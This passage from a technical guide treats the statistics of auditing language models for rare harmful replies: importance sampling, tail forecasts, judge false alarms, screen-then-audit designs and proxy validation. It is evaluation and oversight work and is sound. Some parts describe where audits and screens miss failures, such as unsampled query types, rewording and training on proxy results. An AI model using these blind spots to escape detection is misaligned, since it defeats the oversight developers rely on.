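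The reference is unreliable for the rarest failures. One failure in 10,000 replies is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests with no failures in 10,000 replies. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low for any feasible amount of plain sampling to confirm.

Liu and colleagues repeated the method on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples per run and compared the average of five runs with a reference from 10,000 ordinary replies. The last column shows the error of their own method, described below.

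| Type of harm | Reference | Importance sampling | Error | Error of Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 26% |

These failures are too common to show the advantage of either method. By the standard error formula, five plain samples of the same size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. Importance sampling also produced harmful replies in only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of samples, so steering seems to have had little effect in this experiment. An evaluator should check that the proposal fails more often than the target before relying on it.

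Liu and colleagues generate every token with the original model. Their method pauses partway through the replies, copies the unfinished ones that look most likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. If one of 100 unfinished replies looks likely to become harmful, the method might continue 50 copies of it, each with a weight of 1/5,000 instead of 1/100. These weights let the method estimate a rate, which the search in Value Probes can't do. On a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version of the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

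Both methods require access to the target's internals, but Eshra and colleagues' method works on models that return only text. It multiplies the probabilities of increasingly severe events, each given the one before. If 10% of prompts lead to a very long reply, and 10% of those lead to an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long reply is 1%. They used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long replies, with as few as 200 evaluations. They say the results don't estimate how often this happens in real use, because the prompts come from a mathematical distribution built on another model's vocabulary.

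### Risk across queries and risk across replies

Importance sampling can measure a tiny failure probability on the audit queries, but it can't detect failures that occur only on other queries. Suppose model A always fails on one query in a million and never on the rest, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every query. If every user asks a different question once, the two models fail equally often. But importance sampling on 1,000 audit queries would probably give an estimate of zero for model A and about one in a million for model B.

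Forecasting from the highest scores is meant to account for queries missing from the sample, but it would also fail on model A, because the dangerous query can't be predicted from the audit queries. The forecast works only if risk rises gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones.

A low estimate for one wording of a request is weak evidence about the request in general, because rewording it can change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the target's safety training. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply within 100 tries to 11% of a subset of the original requests, but to 61% when the researchers used the riskiest rewording of each.

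An evaluator can combine the methods by using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities that the forecast needs. If the probabilities are around 1 in 10,000, plain sampling would need about 100,000 replies per query to see ten failures, or 100 million replies for 1,000 queries. Importance sampling with 500 samples per query would need 500,000 samples in total. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator that could supply these probabilities. Jones and colleagues also suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, to save money.

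Angell and colleagues tested part of this combination. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the chance that at least one of a given number of the others would exceed a chosen risk level, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting results for new requests.

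### Queries the audit lacks

A forecast can be badly wrong if real queries differ from those in the audit. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to only the mildest attempts to extract the password, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of queries can look almost identical on average and still differ by any amount at the extremes. The evaluator can't detect this problem from the audit's data alone, and has to score a sample of real queries and compare the highest scores with those from the audit.

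A rare type of query can cause the same error even if the audit is a fair sample. A type that makes up one query in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from an audit of 1,000, but a million real queries would include about 100 queries of that type. If the audit missed the type, fitting a different curve wouldn't help, because the data contain no information about it. The evaluator can add known types of attack to the audit, forecast each type separately, and weight the forecasts by how common each type is among real queries.

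The scores may also follow a curve instead of a line. If the highest scores rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low. An evaluator can check for this by plotting the scores and comparing the forecasts from lines fitted to the top 10 and the top 50. A large difference suggests either a curve or too little data.

### Judge errors at very low rates

If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the measured rate will be about 1,000 times too high. The usual correction, which uses a carefully graded random sample, is impractical here because showing that the judge's false-alarm rate is below one in a million would take about three million harmless replies without a false alarm. A person would have to read about 1,000 flagged replies in every million to find perhaps one real failure.

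False alarms matter more when each request is sampled many times. With 10,000 replies per request, a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the target never failed. Angell and colleagues' judge flagged only 18% of requests for Olmo 3 7B, one of the models they tested. If false alarms fall evenly across requests, the judge's false-alarm rate on that model's replies must be below about 1 in 50,000, but it could be higher for the other models. False alarms could also distort forecasts, because the ten highest scores may belong to the queries whose replies the judge wrongly flags most often.

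In importance sampling, a single false alarm can make the estimate far too high. Suppose the target gives a particular refusal half the time and the proposal gives it a quarter of the time, so its weight is 2. If the judge wrongly flags it once in 1,000 samples, this adds 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times the true rate in the toy example. The evaluator should read the flagged replies with the largest weights first.

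Broadening the definition of harm after sampling can also cause errors, because the proposal may rarely produce the replies that newly count as harmful. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic and reused the old samples, the importance sampling estimate went from 3% too high to 58% too low.

### A few replies with most of the weight

Suppose the target in the toy example has a third harmful reply, C, with a probability of 0.0001, and the proposal gives C with a probability of only 0.001. The true failure rate is now 0.0002 and C's weight is 0.1. About 90% of the time, 100 samples won't include C, and the estimate will be around half the true rate. If C appears once, the estimate will be more than five times the true rate.

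The *effective sample size* measures how evenly the weights are spread. For the harmful replies it is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the original example, the 51 harmful replies have an effective sample size of 43. Adding one copy of C reduces it to 1.2, which shows that the estimate now depends almost entirely on that reply. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, importance sampling had effective sample sizes between 1 and 6. However, a high value doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate, because a sample without C would still have an effective size of about 43.

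### Behaviour that takes several turns

Angell and colleagues tested only single replies. They describe an extension to conversations in which another model plays the user. It multiplies the weights from all the turns, which makes them more uneven as the conversation gets longer. If the weights for each turn are independent and log-normal, and their logarithms have a variance of 0.5, the effective sample size after T turns is e^(−0.5T) of the actual size. That is 61% for one turn, 0.7% for ten and about one in three million for thirty.

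The forecasting method can treat a whole scenario as a query and estimate its elicitation probability by rerunning it. But running each of 1,000 scenarios 100 times would cost about $98,000 at the worked example's price, and 100 runs can't reliably measure probabilities much below 1%. If sampled full conversations contain failures but the single-reply estimates are near zero, the behaviour probably takes several turns to develop.

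### Checking against held-back data

To check a forecast, an evaluator with 1,000 scored queries can fit the line on a random 100, forecast the highest score among the other 900, and repeat this with many random splits. All rewordings of a request should stay on the same side of the split. This measures the error only for a ninefold extrapolation, and the error for a thousandfold one could be much larger. The evaluator can also leave out one type of attack and see whether the forecast from the other types would have covered it. If not, an attack type that nobody thought to include could cause an equally large error.

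The evaluator can use plain sampling to check some of the importance-sampling estimates, choosing requests that weren't used to set up the proposal. A request with an estimated failure probability of 1% should produce about ten failures in 1,000 ordinary replies. If the estimate is right, three or fewer failures, or 18 or more, would be unlikely. When the rate is too low for this check, the evaluator needs a second estimate from a proposal with a different steering strength. If the two estimates are very different, at least one is wrong, and the evaluator shouldn't report either as the failure rate.

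## Screening first, then auditing in full where it matters

A cheap test doesn't have to replace the full audit. An evaluator can also use one to choose which scenarios to audit in full:

1. Run the cheap test, called the *screen*, on every scenario.
2. Run the full audit on every scenario the screen flags.
3. Run the full audit on a random sample of the scenarios it doesn't flag.

The random sample is worth keeping even though it rarely turns up a failure, because without it nobody knows how many failures the screen missed.

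### An example with 10,000 scenarios

Suppose 200 of 10,000 scenarios would fail the full audit. The screen uses only the opening question and has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Would fail the full audit | Would pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 490 | 630 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,310 | 9,370 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Screening cuts the number of full audits to 6.3% of the original, and 22% of the flagged scenarios are real failures. The cost falls less, to 15% of the original. At the earlier prices of about $0.98 for a full conversation and $0.09 for an opening question, auditing everything would cost $9,800, while the screen costs $900 and the 630 full audits cost $617. Auditing 300 unflagged scenarios adds $294, for a total of $1,811.

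### Why the unflagged scenarios need a sample

The evaluator sees 140 failures among 630 flagged scenarios. The result would be the same if the screen had missed no failures, or 600.

Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 had a biopsy, which found disease in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 had a biopsy, which found disease in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity seems to be 50/55, or 91%. But scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cases with an abnormal scan and 50 with a normal one, so the adjusted sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

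In the audit example, each of the 300 sampled scenarios represents 9,370/300, or about 31. The table shows what the evaluator might find.

| Failures among the 300 | Chance | Estimated missed failures | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 0 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 28% | 31 | 82% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 27% | 62 | 69% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 17% | 94 | 60% | 2.3% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 125 or more | 53% or less | 2.6% or more |

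The screen missed 60 failures, but a sample of 300 of the 9,370 unflagged scenarios contains none of them about 15% of the time. A sample with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 1%, so as many as 94 of the unflagged scenarios could still be failures. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity because it found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

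The limit of 94 is correct only if the full audit catches every failure. If it catches 80%, the limit rises to about 117. The evaluator also has to use the same full audit on both groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking negative results with a different, weaker test makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

### Estimating the overall failure rate

Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged scenarios, n₁ and n₀ the numbers audited in full, and f₁ and f₀ the shares of those that fail. With N scenarios in total, the estimated failure rate is

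(N₁ × f₁ + N₀ × f₀) / N,

and its variance is the sum, over the two groups, of

(group's share of all scenarios)² × f(1 − f)/n × (1 − n/(group size)).

The last factor is zero for a group that the evaluator audits completely, so in the example all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. With two failures among the 300, the estimate is

(630 × 0.222 + 9,370 × 0.00667) / 10,000 = 2.0%,

with a standard error of 0.43 points. The usual 95% interval would run from 1.2% to 2.9%, but its lower end is impossible, because 142 of the 10,000 scenarios have already failed. The Wilson interval for 2 failures in 300 implies between 17 and 225 missed failures, which gives an overall rate of 1.6% to 3.6%.

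The screen's sensitivity is even less certain, with a range of 38% to 89%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), an article about searching legal documents, criticises vendors for implying that a sample's margin of error also applies to the share of relevant documents found. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calculates that a simple random sample would need to contain about 385 relevant documents to estimate that share, which means sampling 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. In the audit example, failures take the place of relevant documents, and there are only 200 in total.

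### Dividing the budget between flagged and unflagged scenarios

A full audit is about 35 times as likely to find a failure in a flagged scenario as in an unflagged one. An evaluator who mainly wants to find failures should therefore audit the flagged scenarios first.

For estimating the failure rate, the best division is *Neyman allocation*, which makes each group's number of full audits proportional to

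group size × √(f(1 − f)).

This is 630 × 0.416 = 262 for the flagged group and 9,370 × 0.080 = 747 for the unflagged group, so about three-quarters of the full audits should go to unflagged scenarios. The table compares this split with other plans.

| Plan | Full audits | Total cost | Failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, then all 630 flagged and 300 unflagged | 930 | $1,811 | 142 | 0.42 points |
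| Screen, then 241 flagged and 689 unflagged | 930 | $1,811 | 58 | 0.30 points |
| No screen, random sample | 1,848 | $1,811 | 37 | 0.29 points |
| Screen, then all 630 flagged and 1,000 unflagged | 1,630 | $2,497 | 146 | 0.22 points |

For the same money, a random sample without a screen estimates the failure rate as accurately as the best two-stage plan. The screen helps more with finding failures. An evaluator who wants to estimate the rate and find failures can audit all the flagged scenarios and 1,000 unflagged ones for about a quarter of the cost of auditing everything.

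Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that the evaluator doesn't yet know. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates them from a pilot of ten items per group. If x of a group's m pilot items fail, the estimated rate is (x + ½)/(m + 1), so a group with no pilot failures isn't given a rate of zero and left with almost no budget. In the example, a pilot with two failures in the flagged group and none in the unflagged group would put 88% of the remaining audits into the unflagged group. The ideal share is 74%, but the standard error rises only from 0.30 to 0.33 points. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead keeps adjusting the allocation as results arrive.

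The evaluator can also divide the unflagged scenarios by their screen scores. Suppose 45 of the 60 missed failures are among the 1,000 unflagged scenarios that scored closest to the threshold. Auditing 111 of those and 189 of the rest would reduce the variance of the estimate by 44% compared with a simple random sample of 300.

Measured gains can be smaller. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped exam questions by how uncertain a small model was about them and used the groups to test a larger model. The squared error was 84% of that from a random sample of the same size. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), the gain depends on how often the cheap rater is wrong, whether its errors are concentrated in particular cases, and how much the careful grades vary. An evaluator can also apply prediction-powered inference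 within each group, as *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes.

### When screening stops paying

The next table keeps the same screen but changes the number of real failures among the 10,000 scenarios. Costs leave out the unflagged sample.

| Failure rate | Flagged | Real failures among them | Missed | Cost per failure found: with screen | Random full audits |
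|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 507 | 7 (1%) | 3 | $199 | $980 |
| 1% | 565 | 70 (12%) | 30 | $21 | $98 |
| 2% | 630 | 140 (22%) | 60 | $11 | $49 |
| 10% | 1,150 | 700 (61%) | 300 | $2.90 | $9.80 |
| 50% | 3,750 | 3,500 (93%) | 1,500 | $1.31 | $1.96 |

If s is the cost of screening one scenario, c the cost of a full audit and q the share of scenarios flagged, screening finds failures more cheaply than random full audits when

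s/c < sensitivity − q.

Here s/c is 0.09, and the screen stops saving money above a failure rate of about 86%, because it flags so many scenarios that q approaches its sensitivity. A screen that flags scenarios at random never saves money, because its sensitivity equals q.

At low failure rates, screening still finds about five times as many failures for the same effort, but false alarms keep the number of full audits near 500 no matter how rare failures become. When the failure rate is 0.1%, 99% of the flagged scenarios are false alarms.

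The evaluator also learns little about the overall failure rate. If the screen finds 7 failures and a sample of 300 unflagged scenarios contains none, the rate could be anywhere from 0.07% to about 1%. To show that the screen missed no more failures than it found, the evaluator would need to audit about 3,000 unflagged scenarios and find no failures. The whole procedure would then cost 44% as much as auditing every scenario.

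For estimating a rate, the saving doesn't depend on how common failures are. With the best division of the budget, the number of full audits needed, as a share of the number in a random sample with the same precision, is approximately

(√(Se × (1 − Sp)) + √((1 − Se) × Sp))²,

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. This is 52% for the example's screen. Saving 48% of the full audits covers the cost of screening everything only if the random sample would have included more than about a fifth of all scenarios. With half-price batches for the screen, the break-even point is about a tenth.

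### Two studies that checked unflagged cases

Two studies from 2026 had people check cases that a cheap first stage had passed over, although neither was auditing a model for misbehaviour.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) searched transcripts of agent tests for four kinds of flaw in the tests themselves, such as answers left where the agent could find them. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scanned every transcript. People then graded samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, and the researchers weighted the results to account for each transcript's chance of selection.

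For leaked answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 70%, the same as the screen in the example, but a specificity of only 84%. At that specificity, the screen would flag 1,708 scenarios instead of 630. Sensitivity varied widely between flaws and models, from 93% for GPT-5.4 on guessable answers to 17% (interval 0 to 46%) for Sonnet on broken tools. Flagging a transcript when either model flagged it caught 61 to 93% of flawed transcripts, but also flagged 13 to 20% of sound ones.

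The people grading the test transcripts could see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The researchers wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate each sensitivity, but struggled to find that many even though they sampled flagged transcripts more heavily.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to pick out conversations about mental health from 5,000 health conversations. Clinicians reviewed the 641 that the model had selected or marked as ambiguous, mixed with 150 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. They accepted 587 of the 641 and 9 of the 150.

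Nine of the 150 sampled rejects were relevant. At that 6% rate, about 262 of the 4,359 rejected conversations would be relevant, and the screen's sensitivity would be about 69%. The researchers had decided in advance to search again if the rate exceeded 5%. The second search added 14 conversations, and the clinicians then accepted 1 of 25 newly sampled rejects (4%), so the search ended. But if the true rate were still 6%, a sample of 25 would contain no more than one relevant conversation about 55% of the time. Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that around 6% of the rejected conversations may still be relevant.

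Screening systems for live traffic often work differently. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), an activation probe scores every conversation, and a more compute-intensive classifier checks those with middling scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that combining the two kinds of test keeps most of the classifier's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone. An auditor who copied this design would still need to sample the low-scoring conversations, because the classifier never checks them.

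### Flash-HELM and the search for the best model

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) ranked models using a first stage that takes little compute. Their Flash-HELM procedure finds a new model's place in the ranking on HELM, a broad set of ability tests. It starts with 20 examples and, if necessary, increases the sample to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set.

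After each round, the evaluator works out the best rank the model could plausibly have, given the margin of error for that sample size. Low ranks need little precision, so testing stops if even that rank is low enough for the current sample size to be sufficient. Suppose a rank based on a sample of 20 can be off by six places. A model in 30th place could be 24th at best, which is still in the lowest tier (20th and below), so testing stops. A model in 12th place could be sixth, so it moves on to the next round. For seven models that the researchers hadn't used to design the procedure, the ranks were close to those from the full test, with up to 200 times less computation.

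Screening on a small sample suits a search for the best model because a weak model gets many answers wrong, so even a few questions will reveal it. But a sample of 20 will usually miss a rare failure.

The procedure also puts its testing effort in the wrong place for a safety audit. Flash-HELM stops testing models that do badly and continues with those that do well. An auditor looking for the safest model can likewise stop testing a model if many of its first conversations are dangerous. But a developer who needs to find hidden failures in a particular model can't drop it from the test because it did badly, or approve it because 20 conversations were clean.

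Even for rankings, the method has limits. When Perlitz and colleagues resampled the HELM data with every example included, models with neighbouring ranks often swapped places. They also found that removing examples did little harm, while removing whole datasets made the rankings much less reliable. This suggests it would be better for an audit to run fewer scenarios for each kind of behaviour than to drop some kinds altogether.

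### Validating a proxy before relying on it

To validate a proxy, evaluators run both the proxy and the full audit on several models. They set the threshold and any correction on the older models, then apply both unchanged to the newest, to imitate how they will use the proxy.

The evaluator should report score error, rank agreement and missed severe failures separately. Suppose the proxy estimates a 4% failure rate for the newest of six models, the full audit finds 6%, and both tests rank the model third. The score is off by two percentage points and the rank is right, but the proxy could still be unsuitable as a screen if it flagged only 7 of the 12 severe failures in the full audit. With so few severe failures, its sensitivity to them could be anywhere from 32% to 81%.

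Holding out one model gives only one measurement of score error. With six models, the evaluator can also predict the fifth from the first four and the fourth from the first three. Testing rank agreement takes even more models, because a random ordering of five models has about a 1 in 24 chance of reaching a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 with the true order.

The full audit is also uncertain, so some of the proxy's apparent error may come from the audit itself. Running the full audit twice on the same model shows how much its results vary by chance.

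Developers who use a proxy to approve releases should also check how often it leads to the same decision as the full audit. She and Lin also recommend counting false alarms and missed regressions (new versions that are worse in ways the proxy doesn't show) at the thresholds developers actually use.

The full audit's verdict must come from careful grading rather than another proxy label. In Weon and Kang's refusal test, the score's AUROC was 0.985 against the keyword-search labels but 0.592 against the judge's labels, although that result was sensitive to how the judge labelled refusals.

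### When to validate again

A new generation of models can fail in different ways or at different points in a conversation, so the screen's sensitivity may change. The unflagged sample in each audit is too small to detect such a change reliably. If the number of missed failures doubled from 60 to 120, the expected number in a sample of 300 would rise from about two to about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

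Changing the judge can shift scores while barely changing the ranking. In Flathers and colleagues' tests of 20 models, three judges produced almost the same ranking, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores averaging 0.12 higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who switched from Haiku to Gemini but kept the same pass mark would approve some models that would have failed under Haiku.

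Training on the proxy's results makes the proxy less sensitive. Suppose a developer trains the model in the example to handle the 140 failures that the proxy flagged, and this fixes 120 of them but none of the 60 it missed. Flagged failures fall by 86%, from 140 to 20, while total failures fall by 60%, from 200 to 80. The proxy now catches only 20 of the 80 remaining failures, so its sensitivity has dropped from 70% to 25%. The developer needs to audit new scenarios in full to measure the improvement.

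### What an audit report must disclose

A reader can judge a shortcut only if the report includes enough information to recalculate the result:

- How many scenarios there were at the start, where they came from, and how many the evaluator removed before the screen. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* criticises legal reviews that validate only the final search tool and ignore relevant documents lost to earlier keyword filters.
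- What the screen does, which text or activations it reads, its threshold, and whether the evaluator chose that threshold before seeing the results.
- How many scenarios were in the flagged and unflagged groups, how many of each the evaluator audited in full, how they selected them, and how many failed. Conversations lost to refusals or technical faults need their own count.
- The estimated failure rate with its interval, and an upper limit on missed failures even if the sample found none. In the example with two failures among the 300, the report would give a rate of 2.0% (1.6% to 3.6%) and 17 to 225 missed failures.
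- Which models the evaluator used to validate the screen, which they held out, and the score error, rank agreement and missed severe failures on the held-out models.
- The exact versions of the auditor and judge, and whether the people who graded transcripts knew what the screen had flagged.
- Whether the developer trained the target on the screen's scenarios or scores, or had access to them.
- The cost of the audit and the comparisons it is too imprecise to support. Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting both for any benchmark.

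The evaluator should also release the transcripts where privacy and security allow. Weon and Kang sampled studies that use cheap scores to decide which cases need a more expensive model, and found none that had released the replies needed to repeat their check.
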